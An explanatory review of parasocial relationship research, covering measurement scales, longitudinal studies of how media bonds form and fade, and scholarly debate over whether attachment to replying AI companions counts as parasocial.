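# What parasocial relationship research predicts about long-term attachment to AI companions

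## What parasocial relationships and AI companions are

A parasocial relationship is a lasting, one-sided bond that a person forms with a media figure, such as a television host, a singer or a character in a series. The figure does not know that the person exists, but the bond continues between broadcasts, and losing it can hurt. Researchers have studied such bonds since 1956. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Unlike the figures in this research, AI companions can reply, so it is unclear how well the research predicts what happens to people who grow attached to them.

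There is some reason to expect the older findings to carry over, because in both cases a person forms a bond from a voice, a manner and a feeling of being spoken to, without meeting anyone. An equally clear reason for doubt is that the classic theory began with relationships that lacked contingent responses, meaning replies that depend on what the person has just said or done. A chatbot gives such replies, whereas a newsreader says good evening to everybody.

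### Intimacy at a distance

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction in "Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction", an essay that the journal *Psychiatry* published in 1956. They watched and listened to radio and television personalities and ran no experiments, according to AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction*, a university reference page.

In rough outline, Horton and Wohl describe a host who looks into the camera and makes small talk as if to one person, pausing for answers that the viewer supplies silently or aloud. They called this a "simulacrum of conversational give-and-take", a phrase that Li, Wang and Tan (2026) still treat as the classic definition in *Characterising the Influence of Parasocial Experience on the Media Figures’ Audiences*. The host returns at the same hour the next day. The viewer learns the jokes and the moods, and after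 some months the two have something like a shared history, although only one of them has lived it. The host controls the whole exchange, so a viewer who dislikes how it is going can switch off but cannot argue or ask for anything different.

One of their examples comes close to a modern companion app. Jean King built a cult following from the late 1940s as "Lonesome Gal", a radio character whom the University of Missouri–Kansas City describes as a virtual girlfriend to everyman. Listeners in Dayton, Ohio, tuned in for 15 minutes a week. King spoke as though to each of them alone, but she could not hear them, and they all heard the same words.

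Horton and Wohl's essay contained two ideas, parasocial interaction and the parasocial relationship. Schramm, Liebers and colleagues (2024) report in *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* that researchers in the 1980s still used the two terms largely without distinction, and that only the work of the following three decades separated them. Parasocial interaction is the feeling, during exposure, of being in a two-way exchange with a media figure. A parasocial relationship is the bond that continues between exposures. AURA Lab gives the example of a long-time viewer of a nightly news anchor who talks back to the screen, misses the anchor on vacation days and may grieve when the anchor retires. Talking back is part of the interaction, while missing the anchor and grieving are part of the relationship. Repeated interaction can help build a relationship,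 but viewers also grow fond of drama characters who never look at the camera.

The distinction matters more with chatbots than it did with television. A conversation with an AI companion really does go both ways, at least in the sense that each reply depends on the last message, so the feeling of exchange is no longer simply an illusion. Scholars dispute whether "parasocial" is still the right word. The time between conversations looks more familiar, with the person thinking about the companion, missing it and looking forward to the next talk.

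### How researchers measure the bond

Most studies measure the bond by questionnaire. The best known is the 20-item Parasocial Interaction Scale, which Rubin, Perse and Powell published in 1985. A 10-item version followed two years later. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements about a particular figure. Paraphrased, these include "this person makes me feel at ease, as if I were with a friend", "I miss this person when I haven't watched for a long time" and "if I came across a news story about this person, I would read it".

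Someone could agree with all three items while the television is off. None of them concerns a sense of exchange in the moment, so despite its name the scale mostly measures relationships. *Enriching research of parasocial experiences through better measurement of parasocial processing (PSP)* (Möri, Mangold and Fahr, 2026) makes this criticism, following work by Dibble and colleagues in 2016. In the paper's two surveys of 500 US adults each, respondents completed the short form of Rubin's scale and a newer scale by Hartmann and Goldhoorn, whose items do concern interaction, such as whether the character seemed to know that the viewer was there or to react to what the viewer did. On a scale from 1 to 5, Rubin's items averaged 3.2 in both surveys, while the newer items averaged 1.4 in one and 1.5 in the other. Möri and colleagues asked some respondents to recall a character they disliked or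 had barely engaged with, so these averages don't describe a typical fan. The gap between them is still meaningful because the same people rated the same character on both scales.

Researchers have been slow to act on the criticism. Schramm and colleagues found Rubin's scale in 86 of 281 studies published between 2016 and 2020, far more than any other instrument. Older results reported as "parasocial interaction" are therefore often about parasocial relationships, which makes them more useful for studying long-term attachment.

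Using these scales for chatbots creates another problem. One questionnaire that Möri and colleagues used, Tukachinsky's scale of parasocial relationships, begins most of its items by supposing that the character was a real person, and then asks whether the respondent could confide in the character or count on help. Users of an AI companion don't need to suppose this, since many of them already confide in it. A television viewer who agrees that a character "reacted to what I said or did" is under an illusion, but a chatbot user who agrees is describing what happened. We would therefore learn little from finding that a chatbot averaged 4 and a talk-show host 3. It is safer to compare what predicts high scores within each group, such as whether lonelier people score higher than others.

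### What counts as an AI companion

The term "AI companion" covers two kinds of product. Dedicated companion apps, such as Replika, offer a named character with a personality, and their makers market them as company. General chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are built for searching, writing and office work, but some people also use them for comfort or conversation. The difference affects what a study can show, because people who install a companion app are already looking for a companion, whereas people who confide in a general chatbot may have started using it for other tasks.

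Estimates of how many people do either vary widely, mostly because surveys define companionship differently. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 4% said they ever used chatbots for companionship, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 42% to search for information. In the same survey, one in five adults under 30 said they used chatbots for emotional support. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) put the figure at 27% of US adults who use the internet, under a much broader definition that includes many kinds of emotional and social use. Nearly all American adults use the internet, so the different base explains little of the gap between 4% and 27%. The 4% figure is probably closer to the share of adults who would call their own use companionship, while the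 27% figure may be a better guide to how many could become attached.

Use is more common among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people in several countries, 33% of whom said they had an AI companion. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 26% of respondents had both, or nearly four in five of those with an AI companion. In the United States, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used an AI chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which reported on a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. That figure includes homework help, so it measures how many children have access, not whether they form bonds.

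The older research includes few studies of several of these groups. Schramm and colleagues found that only about 3% of the studies with human participants dealt with children and another 3% with adolescents. Young adults were the most studied group. Only 11 of the 281 studies covered romantic bonds, which some companion apps offer. Of the 59 more recent studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, one concerned a generative AI chatbot.

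### A strong bond is not yet a harmful one

Public debate about AI companions tends to conflate how strong the bond is, whether the person depends on it, and whether it is harmful.

Intensity is the strength of the bond, which Rubin's scale and related scales mainly measure. Psychologists use "attachment" to mean an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to another and takes comfort from it. Attachment is neither good nor bad in itself. Emotional dependence means, more specifically, that the person needs the companion to feel all right and is distressed when it is unavailable. Harm means that the person's life gets worse. It includes problematic use, which the person cannot control and which damages the rest of life, such as sleep, work or friendships.

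Bond strength, dependence and harm are separate outcomes. The viewer who misses the news anchor has a strong bond, but nothing in the example suggests that the viewer is worse off for it. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening, enjoys it, and isn't bothered when the service goes down for a day may have just as strong a bond without being dependent. A user who cannot settle to anything until the service is back is dependent, and one who has stopped answering friends' calls because of the companion has been harmed. Harm can also occur without much of a bond, for example when someone in a crisis gets dangerous advice from a chatbot they have used twice. A stronger bond may well raise the risk of dependence and harm, but that needs to be tested and cannot be inferred from a high score on a bonding scale.

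Li and colleagues recount that scholars once dismissed parasocial bonds as pathological but now regard them as a common part of how people relate to media. This change of view does not settle whether bonds with AI companions are pathological, because the evidence behind it mostly concerns intensity. Forster (2023), in *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*, observes that researchers tend to treat parasocial relationships as a single quantity that only goes up or down. Researchers have rarely studied dependence. Li and colleagues classified 42 of their 59 studies as work on relationships and just one as work on "parasocial attachment", which they define as a deep tie marked by trust, longing and dependence. They attribute this partly to the lack of a standard measure. Because their definition makes dependence part of attachment, it cannot be used to test whether attachment leads to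 dependence.

### What a correlation can show

Most of the evidence on both sides is correlational. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, describes how closely two measurements follow a straight-line relationship. It ranges from −1 (a perfect line, with one falling as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (a perfect line, with both rising together). Squaring *r* gives the proportion of variation the two measurements share.

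In one of the surveys by Möri and colleagues, for example, respondents who reacted outwardly to a character, by pulling faces, commenting aloud or gesturing at the screen, also tended to score higher on Rubin's scale (*r* = 0.33). Squaring that correlation gives about 0.11, so outward reactions and bond strength shared about 11% of their variation. Guessing a person's bond score from their reactions would typically produce an error only about 6% smaller than guessing the average for everybody. By contrast, feeling what the character feels and having compassion for the character correlated with Rubin's scale at 0.86, or 74% shared variation. A correlation of 0.33 is respectable in psychology, and it can describe a real tendency in a large group while being nearly useless for identifying which individuals are at risk.

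It also doesn't show what causes what. Talking to the screen may strengthen the bond, people who already have a bond may talk to the screen more, or living alone may increase both. Any of these could produce the 0.33, and a cross-sectional study, which measures people once, cannot distinguish between them however many people take part. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported a link between how young people use chatbots and their mental health, which is open to the same range of explanations. Troubled children may turn to chatbots, some kinds of use may make children more troubled, or a bad year at school may cause both.

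A longitudinal study measures the same people more than once. If loneliness in March predicts a stronger bond in June, after accounting for the bond's strength in March, the order is consistent with loneliness strengthening the bond, though something unmeasured could still be driving both. An experiment addresses this problem by randomly assigning people, for example, to chat with a companion daily or not at all, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. But people assigned to use a companion may not resemble those who seek one out, and few experiments run long enough for a deep bond to form. Audience research relies heavily on surveys, the weakest design. Surveys made up 59% of the studies that Schramm and colleagues reviewed and experiments 25%, and long-term effects remained one of the main gaps.

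These limits shape the test for each claim from audience research. Suppose lonelier viewers form stronger bonds with television characters. The predictor transfers if lonelier users also form stronger bonds with AI companions, fails if adequate studies find no connection among users, and reverses if lonelier users form weaker bonds. It is untested if nobody has studied the connection, or if the only sample was too small to detect one. The outcome must also be the same. If loneliness predicts intensity among viewers but dependence among chatbot users, the second finding may be important, but it does not confirm the prediction. Where studies conflict, longitudinal and experimental evidence counts for more than a single survey, even a much larger one.

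## How parasocial bonds change over time

Researchers have studied parasocial bonds for seventy years but have seldom measured the same person's bond more than once. Most of the evidence on how a bond develops comes from a handful of follow-up studies, nearly all of which lasted only weeks. Participants tended to form a bond quickly, and it often changed little afterward. Some of the studies found clear growth, though, and the reasons for it matter for predicting attachment to AI companions.

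### Many studies, few of them longitudinal

Longitudinal studies of parasocial bonds are still "rare", according to Schramm and colleagues, despite growing interest in the subject. They found that researchers published more studies between 2016 and 2020 than in the previous sixty years. Methods also improved a little between the two periods. The share of experiments rose by about eight percentage points, and surveys accounted for most of the matching decline. But an experiment that ends after one viewing can only show how a bond starts. Even researchers who studied binge-watching, which by definition involves long exposure, did not measure people in several waves.

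Breves and van Berlo wrote in *Causal Dynamics of Parasocial Relationships* (2025) that the field still relied heavily on cross-sectional surveys and experiments. They are developing a standard method for showing people the same media figure repeatedly and measuring the bond each time. Some longer studies exist, but attachment is not always their main concern. For *The test of time*, Azhar, Che Wel and Ab Hamid (2025) tracked bonds with social media influencers for a year, focusing on brand attitudes and purchase intentions.

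The samples are narrow too. Of the 252 studies with human participants that Schramm and colleagues reviewed, 31.7% had samples with an average age between 18 and 24, and only 1.2% concerned older adults. Another 26.2% studied adults without giving their ages, and Schramm and colleagues suspect that these were also mostly young adults, who are the easiest to recruit. Women outnumbered men in 42.8% of the studies and were the only participants in a further 10.7%, while only two studies had all-male samples. The results therefore apply best to young women at universities. There is little evidence on how a bond develops in a 14-year-old boy or a 75-year-old widower, both plausible users of AI companions.

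### Viewers who meet a character for the first time

The most direct evidence comes from MacNeill's doctoral thesis, *The developmental course of a parasocial relationship* (University of New Brunswick, 2020). MacNeill gave psychology undergraduates a season of a television series to take home, then tracked their bond with the lead character over four weeks of viewing and two weeks afterwards. The final analysis included 80 of the 98 students recruited. Their bond was already moderately strong after their initial exposure to the character, grew by small amounts in the following weeks, and weakened slightly in the two weeks after viewing ended. Distress at losing the character was generally modest and also declined.

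A survey of existing fans could not have shown that the bonds grew quickly at first, because fans formed their bonds before being surveyed. However, the students did not choose the series, so the results give equal weight to those who loved it and those who would soon have stopped watching at home. Bonds may well grow more among people who choose their own characters.

Other studies disagree about whether parasocial bonds grow stronger over time. Möri's (2024) doctoral thesis at the University of Fribourg, *Anytime, anywhere, and with a variety of media characters*, compares two that followed viewers of television series. In Bond (2020), *The Development and Influence of Parasocial Relationships With Television Characters*, participants watched one episode a week of series with gay characters for ten weeks, and their bonds with those characters grew strongly. Siegenthaler, Aegerter and Fahr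 (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study on the Effects of Parasocial Relationships and Breakups*, showed 149 people weekly episodes of the weight-loss contest *The Biggest Loser* and found no growth. Möri regards this second result as a challenge to the theory that bonds develop with repeated exposure. She also cites a study of film heroes and villains by Bonus and colleagues, in which bonds strengthened.

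Differences in design may explain some of the conflict. Siegenthaler and colleagues shortened the episodes and chose the two contestants in advance, so participants had less to watch and little say in whom they followed. Many participants also dropped out, as PsyPost's *Can parasocial relationships with reality TV stars impact health and lifestyle behaviors* (2024) pointed out, possibly leaving a group more inclined to form such bonds. That makes the lack of growth somewhat more surprising. Bond's participants were getting to know characters from a different social group. They may have felt less warmth toward the characters at first and so had more room to grow attached, though this is a guess.

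How much a parasocial bond grows also seems to depend on the media figure. In *The impact of body-positive and fitspirational influencers on body satisfaction*, Breves, Boerman and colleagues (2026) showed participants daily posts from an influencer for three weeks and surveyed them four times. Bonds grew most with an influencer who promoted acceptance of all body types, and did not grow significantly with a fitness influencer or one who posted about other subjects. All three groups saw posts on the same schedule, so repeated exposure alone was not enough to produce a measurable increase.

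Of the 181 people who answered the first survey in that study, 112 answered the last, a loss of 38%. Dropout this high can make bonds appear to strengthen. Suppose, hypothetically, that the 181 people started with an average bond of 2.5 on a five-point scale, and that the 69 who later left had averaged 2.0. The other 112 would have averaged about 2.8 from the beginning. A researcher who compared the first average with the last would see a rise of 0.3 even if nobody's bond had changed. Studies of companion apps face the same problem, since people who don't like an app tend to delete it.

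### Bonds that already exist

*Parasocial relationships as functional social alternatives during pandemic-induced social distancing* (Bond, 2021) followed bonds that people already had, whereas MacNeill's students had to form new ones. It surveyed 166 people four times between April and June 2020. According to *Longitudinal study shows how parasocial relationships changed over time* (Dolan, 2021), each participant named four close friends and four celebrities or fictional characters who felt almost like friends. In later surveys, participants reported how close they felt to each one. Bond had expected friendships to weaken under social distancing, but closeness to friends stayed stable, while closeness to the media figures rose.

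The ratings went up even though participants had picked figures they already felt connected to. When people select their favourites, chance alone tends to pull the next set of ratings down a little, so the rise is better evidence of growth than it may look. But everyone in the study was living through the same spring, so there was no comparison group that carried on as normal. Isolation may have strengthened the bonds, or people may simply have had more time for television. Bond also suggests that people who see their friends only on a screen may begin to process them much as they process media figures, though he says this needs experimental testing.

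Only the research on children covers years. In *Parents' Perceptions of Their Children's Parasocial Relationships*, Aguiar, Richards and colleagues (2019) recontacted 156 parents from two earlier studies for a three-year follow-up, when the children were roughly six to eight. Some children had kept an old favourite, while others had a new one. The researchers used principal components analysis, which finds groups of questionnaire answers that tend to rise and fall together. The parents' answers fell into the same three groups as before: how real the character seemed to the child; the child's attachment to the character and treatment of it as a person; and the child's belief that it had human-like needs. A fourth group, concerning the character's qualities, was new. Aguiar and colleagues see a parallel with how children's real friendships develop. The analysis identifies what these bonds consist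 of, so it cannot show whether they grew stronger.

The same team estimated how long children's bonds last. In *Children's Parasocial Breakups With Media Characters From the Perspective of the Parent* (2019), a study of 138 parents, 51% of the children had had a bond with a character that ended, and those bonds had lasted about two years. This figure leaves out bonds that were still going, so it probably understates how long children's bonds last overall. It also depends on what parents noticed and remembered. Even so, it suggests that some bonds last far longer than most studies have followed adults.

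### Bonds in everyday viewing

Laboratory schedules and pandemics are both unusual conditions. Möri's own research studied people's normal viewing through experience sampling, which means asking them about an experience soon after it happens. For two weeks, a browser extension recorded what 94 people watched on Netflix. Their average age was 23, and 81% were women. After each session, they could name a character and rate their interaction and bond with it. In 203 sessions, for instance when they watched documentaries, they answered that no character had seemed relevant to them. Möri analysed the remaining 357.

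Some people bond readily with almost any character, and the same person may also feel more strongly in one session than in another. Möri separated these two sources of variation with the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance within people)

About 40% of the variation in bond ratings lay between people and 60% between sessions of the same person. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.06 on a five-point scale, so a person's ratings would typically have differed from their own average by about 0.8 points. This doesn't show how much a bond changes from one evening to the next, because viewers could name a different character each time and the 60% also includes measurement error.

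Möri wanted to test an idea from Gleich's 1997 "circle model", in which parasocial interactions strengthen the relationship and the relationship then encourages more interaction. To see whether a particular bond grew, she needed people who had rated the same character more than once. Only 32 people had named the same character at least twice, in 120 sessions altogether. Of the 46 viewer-character pairings, 30 came up exactly twice. This was too little data for the statistical model, so her study could not test the idea.

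Across the full set of sessions, neither session length nor the number of episodes predicted a stronger bond, but people who felt they had watched more intensely reported stronger bonds. One evening's viewing is a poor measure of months of exposure, so this doesn't rule out a slow effect of time. The result does suggest that hours of use are a weak substitute for asking people how absorbed they were.

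### Do bonds develop in stages?

Tukachinsky and Stever argue in *Theorizing development of parasocial engagement* (2018) that a bond may change in kind as well as in strength. They adapted Knapp's model of how relationships between people develop and proposed four stages, each with its own goal. The table condenses their *Supplemental Online Materials (Appendix A) for Theorizing Development of Parasocial Engagement* (2018) and paraphrases the sample statements.

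| Stage | What the person is after | Typical signs | A statement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | An impression of the figure | Curiosity, uncertainty, physical attraction | "I hardly know X, but I might like to" |
| Experimentation | Less uncertainty about the figure | Liking, seeing the figure in other programmes | "I look X up online to find out who X really is" |
| Intensification | Intimacy | A sense of friendship or romance, thoughts of the figure between programmes | "I sometimes wish X could give me advice" |
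| Integration | A place for the figure in the person's own identity | Devotion, comfort from the figure, changes to oneself | "When I am in trouble, I turn to X for comfort" |

Tukachinsky and Stever also propose that different factors advance a parasocial relationship at different stages. For the first stage, they list cues such as screen size and whether the figure addresses the viewer directly. For intensification, they list whether the figure reveals personal information and whether the viewer feels the relationship is reciprocal. Integration depends partly on how satisfying the earlier stages were.

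Tukachinsky and Stever built the model from existing research and proposed it for testing. Follow-up studies have tested it only partly, with mixed results. MacNeill's students had a moderately strong bond almost at once, which fits poorly with a gradual progression from curiosity to intimacy. Many of the statements on the usual questionnaires, such as Rubin's item about feeling at ease as if with a friend, belong to the third stage. A person who agrees with them after a first viewing has either passed through two stages very quickly or skipped them. But Tukachinsky and Stever set no timetable, so speed alone cannot refute the model. Evidence that people often feel devoted to a figure before they feel curious about it would count more heavily against it.

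Slow growth in an overall score is also weak evidence against the model. A viewer might become less curious and more devoted over the same month, and the two changes could cancel out in the total. To detect this, researchers would have to measure the signs of each stage separately and repeatedly in the same people. The children's data slightly support the idea that bonds change in kind, since a new theme appeared as the children grew older. But some of the children had switched characters, so the new theme may have more to do with growing up than with how long the bond had lasted.

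The model also does not describe the gradual fading that MacNeill observed once viewing stopped, because all four of its stages lead towards greater involvement.

### Who starts high and who grows

A researcher can ask why one person has a stronger bond than another, or why one person's bond is growing faster. The answers need not be the same. A simple way to write the course of a bond is:

bond at time *t* = starting level + (growth rate × *t*) + error

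Each person's bond has its own starting level and growth rate. Suppose two viewers of the same series rate their bond with a character on a five-point scale, and over a month one goes from 2.5 to 2.7 and the other from 3.5 to 3.7. If the second viewer feels more similar to the character, similarity predicts the level of the bond but not its growth, because both bonds grew by 0.2.

MacNeill found roughly this pattern. Bonds were stronger among students who felt similar or attracted to the character, identified with the character or wanted to be like them, reported more parasocial interaction, or felt more absorbed in the story. MacNeill found no evidence that any of these variables affected how much the bond changed.

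A study of this size could easily have missed such an effect. With 80 people and the usual threshold for statistical significance, a researcher has at least an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation only if its true value is about 0.31 or more. Growth rates are also harder to measure than levels, particularly when everyone's growth is small. MacNeill's result makes a very strong predictor of growth unlikely under those conditions, but it is compatible with moderate ones.

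Bond's pandemic survey, with twice as many people, did find predictors of growth. Dolan reports that closeness to media figures rose more among people who were more parasocially engaged and among those who scored lower on attachment anxiety, the fear of being abandoned. It also rose more among people whose face-to-face contact had fallen further. This last result fits Tukachinsky and Stever's suggestion that the need to compensate for something missing plays a part in the later stages. It may also explain why MacNeill found nothing similar. The variables MacNeill reports describe how the students related to a character, whereas Bond's participants were going through a large change in their social lives, which is a more natural explanation for a change in a bond.

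Cross-sectional surveys can only compare the strength of people's bonds at one point in time. If a survey finds that a certain kind of viewer has stronger bonds, the difference might have existed from the first episode or developed over years. The same applies to surveys of AI companion users.

### What this would predict for AI companions

The studies suggest that a bond with a new media figure typically forms quickly, grows slightly over the following weeks and fades slowly after contact ends. The evidence for quick formation comes mainly from MacNeill's study. The slight growth is the least certain finding, because Bond found strong growth over ten weeks of television and Siegenthaler and colleagues found none. The evidence for the slow fade comes from two weeks of measurements in one group of students.

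If AI companions were like television characters in every way that matters, most people who were going to bond with one would do so within the first few sessions. The average bond among regular users would be moderately strong after a week and only slightly stronger a month later. Some users' bonds would still grow noticeably, especially if they began to see less of other people. Among users who stopped, the bond would weaken over weeks. Time spent in the app would be a poor measure of the bond's strength.

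Studies that follow AI users over time can test these predictions. Rapid bonding followed by a plateau would support them, provided the researchers had accounted for participants who dropped out. Bonds that took many weeks to appear, or whose average strength kept rising steeply for months, would count against them. The predictions cover weeks or perhaps a few months, so they offer little guidance about someone who has talked to the same companion every day for three years. They also cover only the strength of the bond, which leaves open whether the person will come to depend on the companion.

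The stage model leads to a different forecast. Tukachinsky and Stever expect a bond to intensify when the figure reveals personal things and seems to return the viewer's interest. A television character can do this only through a script that is the same for everybody, and a viewer who watches weekly has to wait for more. A companion app can supply personal talk and apparent interest at any hour, in response to what the user has just said. If these things deepen a bond, the small growth in MacNeill's study may reflect the limits of television, and bonds with AI companions could keep growing well after a bond with a television character would have levelled off. The order of the stages could also change. Tukachinsky and Stever place turning to the figure for comfort in the final stage, but a person may install a companion app because they want comfort that evening.

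## Whether a bond with a chatbot that replies is parasocial

Forecasts based on television audiences are reliable only to the extent that an AI companion resembles a television character. The most obvious difference is that the companion replies. Some scholars hold that a bond with something that replies is not parasocial, while others think the replies only make the same illusion of a relationship more convincing. In popular usage, the term already covers these bonds. Cambridge Dictionary chose "parasocial" as its word of the year for 2025, and its definition includes bonds with an artificial intelligence as well as with celebrities and fictional characters.

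### The case against the word

Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, objects to that definition and to the research that shares its assumption. Banks starts from the one-sidedness of broadcasting, which Banks calls structural non-reciprocity. It depends on who can answer whom, regardless of what either party thinks or feels.

Banks then defines reciprocity as an exchange in which each party's behaviour depends on the other's. The definition doesn't require intentions, equality or human participants. A conversation with a chatbot easily meets it, because the reply depends on the user's message and the user's next message depends on the reply. Banks points out that many chatbots have to reciprocate, because their designers built them to answer every message, even if only to decline a request.

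Banks argues that the bond fails to meet nearly all of Horton and Wohl's criteria for a parasocial relationship. Two parties take turns, and neither controls the conversation alone. The relationship isn't imaginary, because a real system produces real messages, although one participant is artificial. The user also helps create the exchange, whereas the viewer of a serial enters a story someone else has written. Banks adds that with many chatbots, though not all, the system adapts to its user, so the relationship can develop on both sides, and the user puts in effort, for instance by changing how they talk or feeling responsible for the companion's survival.

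Banks also answers some likely objections. To the objection that the relationship is too unequal to be reciprocal, Banks replies that a parent and a small child are unequal too. To the objection that users are taken in by a fiction, Banks cites research in which users know they are talking to a machine and treat its glitches as part of its personality. People project feelings onto their dogs, and nobody calls those bonds parasocial, so the objection that users project feelings onto something that has none also fails. If projection were enough to make a relationship parasocial, nearly every relationship would qualify and the term would no longer be useful.

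The comparison with dogs is the weakest of these replies. An owner may misread what a dog feels, but few people doubt that it feels something, whereas it is disputed whether a chatbot feels anything. The argument also relies heavily on a minimal definition of reciprocity. By this standard, someone playing chess against a computer is in a reciprocal exchange, since each move depends on the one before, yet we would not expect theories of friendship to apply to the game. Banks concedes that the definition is minimalist and defends it as free of untestable assumptions about minds. That is a fair defence, but the argument then shows only that a conversation with a chatbot is an interaction, where the television viewer had only the feeling of one. It does not show how much else the conversation shares with human reciprocity.

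Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, raise a similar objection based on measurement. Their "AI relationship process" framework describes a bond as a sequence in which a chatbot's characteristics shape how users perceive it, those perceptions guide how they communicate with it, and the communication produces attachment. They argue that parasocial theory fits this sequence badly because it assumes a one-sided encounter. Its questionnaires also mix up the interaction with the relationship. One scale for chatbot users combines an item about the interaction, "Interactions with my Replika are reciprocal and mutual", with one about the relationship, "My Replika is like a friend". The total score therefore already includes some of the attachment that a researcher might use it to predict.

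The effect on results can be large. Pentina and colleagues used this scale and found a standardised effect of 0.74, which can be read roughly like a correlation. In Rupprechter and colleagues' own work, the reported link between interaction and attachment fell from 0.73 to 0.20 when they used behavioural indicators instead. If these were simple correlations, the shared variation would drop from 53% to 4%. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, since behavioural indicators may miss what made a conversation matter to someone. But a gap of that size is a good reason to distrust strong effects from mixed scales, whether or not the bond is called parasocial.

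The framework keeps more of parasocial theory than it first appears to. Rupprechter and colleagues accept that chatbots have no lived experience or emotional intent, and that users who infer care from the replies are under an "illusion of mutuality", an idea they trace to Horton and Wohl. In their view, the user and the chatbot both take part in the conversation, but only the user cares about the other.

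### The case for the word

Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024) argue in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial* that even the conversation is less mutual than it looks. They describe it as two lines of one-way communication, one of which is a series of statistical functions. A chatbot says "I", apologises, asks follow-up questions and sounds pleased to help. The user takes its separate outputs as one continuous response from somebody who shares the situation, and fills in whatever context is needed to make that response coherent. The user then infers a personality and may give the chatbot a role, such as therapist, while taking the matching role of patient. As this happens, the user comes to trust the chatbot more, which encourages further disclosure.

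Maeda and Quan-Haase call the central step "projective inference", in which the user attributes the words a system predicts to an agent who meant them. They add that this need not involve delusion, since people may treat a machine as a person out of habit, politeness or play. Banks agrees, so evidence that users know they are talking to a machine does not favor either account.

Part of the argument relies on the outdated claim that language models cannot grasp the context of a conversation. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, cite tests of whether a model can work out that another person holds a false belief. Models from 2022 and 2023 solved about 20% of the tasks, while one from 2024 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children do. Models have improved a great deal since. Users have less to fill in when a system can better track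 what they know and mean.

A second part of Maeda and Quan-Haase's argument, which has held up better, distinguishes parasocial bonds with real people from those with representations of people, such as animated characters. A celebrity earns a living from fans and has to keep meeting their expectations, so both sides have something to lose. A representation has nothing to lose and no responsibilities, and Maeda and Quan-Haase suggest that chatbots that settle into social roles may belong in this group. If so, a bond with a chatbot is in one respect more one-sided than a bond with a pop star, even though the chatbot replies.

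Experiments can test whether the effect of a reply depends on who the user believes sent it. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies in which 492 people had online text conversations based on a standard procedure for making strangers feel close. In emotionally engaging conversations, participants felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. This result fits poorly with a purely structural account, in which the same exchange should count the same whoever the user believes is replying.

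By contrast, in an experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, participants' mood and view of the relationship improved equally whether they believed they were confiding in a chatbot or a human. The label may therefore matter more for closeness than for relief, or more in some kinds of conversation than in others. Neither experiment shows whether the label's effect changes after months with the same companion.

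### The tests that relationship science applies

Smith and colleagues ask whether chatbots meet the definitions that psychologists use for relationships between people, which avoids the dispute over the word "parasocial". The minimum requirement is interdependence, meaning that each partner's actions affect the other. Chatbots meet this requirement, because what users say changes the replies and the replies change how users feel. For a relationship to be close, the influence must also be strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting.

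Frequency is the easiest of these criteria for chatbots to meet. In one survey, 19 Replika users spent an average of two to three hours a day with the app. Microsoft judges its companion XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns in a session, which rose from five in the first version to 23 in the sixth, more than in many human conversations. Chatbots also do fairly well on duration. In a survey of 92 users of companion chatbots, the relationships had lasted almost six months on average and were ongoing.

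Duration in this definition means more than elapsed time, though, because each encounter is supposed to build on earlier ones. Smith and colleagues judged that chatbots fell short here, citing Replika users who complained of having to remind their companions of basic facts, including the users' names. They expected technology to remove this limit soon, so this judgment is the most likely of theirs to be out of date.

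The result on diversity is mixed. People talk to chatbots about science, sex, grief and the news, but they don't do anything else together, such as cooking or eating dinner.

Smith and colleagues see the greatest difference from human relationships in how strongly each party influences the other. Some users report changing their habits on a chatbot's advice, but users can change only what the chatbot says, not the underlying model. The chatbot also has no tangible needs, so users cannot make sacrifices for it. In human couples, making sacrifices can improve both mood and the relationship. Finally, the chatbot cannot choose its user. Someone who downloads a companion is certain that it will show interest, whereas part of the thrill of a new friendship is not knowing whether the other person will want it too.

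Banks would reply that users do make an effort for their companions, and some clearly do. But they choose to make that effort, and the relationship doesn't require it. A chatbot will usually be as friendly as before if its user neglects it, whereas a friend may drift away. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, ask whether getting the benefits of a relationship without having to maintain it could lead people to socialise less with each other, but they raise this as a question for research, not as a finding.

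### Five parts of reciprocity

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. It helps to separate five of them:

- A contingent reply depends on what this person has just said or done.
- Memory of the person means that the other party knows who they are and what has passed between them.
- Mutual disclosure means that both sides reveal personal things.
- Mutual influence means that each side changes the other.
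- Having something at stake means that the other party can gain or lose by how the relationship goes.

The table compares four kinds of partner. The chatbot column draws on Smith and colleagues and on Maeda and Quan-Haase. The other columns describe typical cases, and each has exceptions.

| Part of reciprocity | Television host | Livestreamer | Chatbot | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent reply | None | Occasional, often in front of other viewers | To every message | Usual, but not guaranteed |
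| Memory of the person | None | Perhaps of a few regulars | Partial, depending on the product | Yes |
| Mutual disclosure | The host discloses, to everybody at once | The streamer discloses to everybody; some viewers disclose in the chat | The user discloses; the chatbot produces disclosures with no life behind them | Yes |
| Mutual influence | Strong on the viewer; the audience affects the host only as a mass | Strong on the viewer; the chat can steer a broadcast | Can be strong on the user; the user changes only the conversation | Yes |
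| Something at stake | Income and reputation, but not this viewer in particular | The same, with regulars mattering more | Nothing for the chatbot; revenue for its company | Yes |

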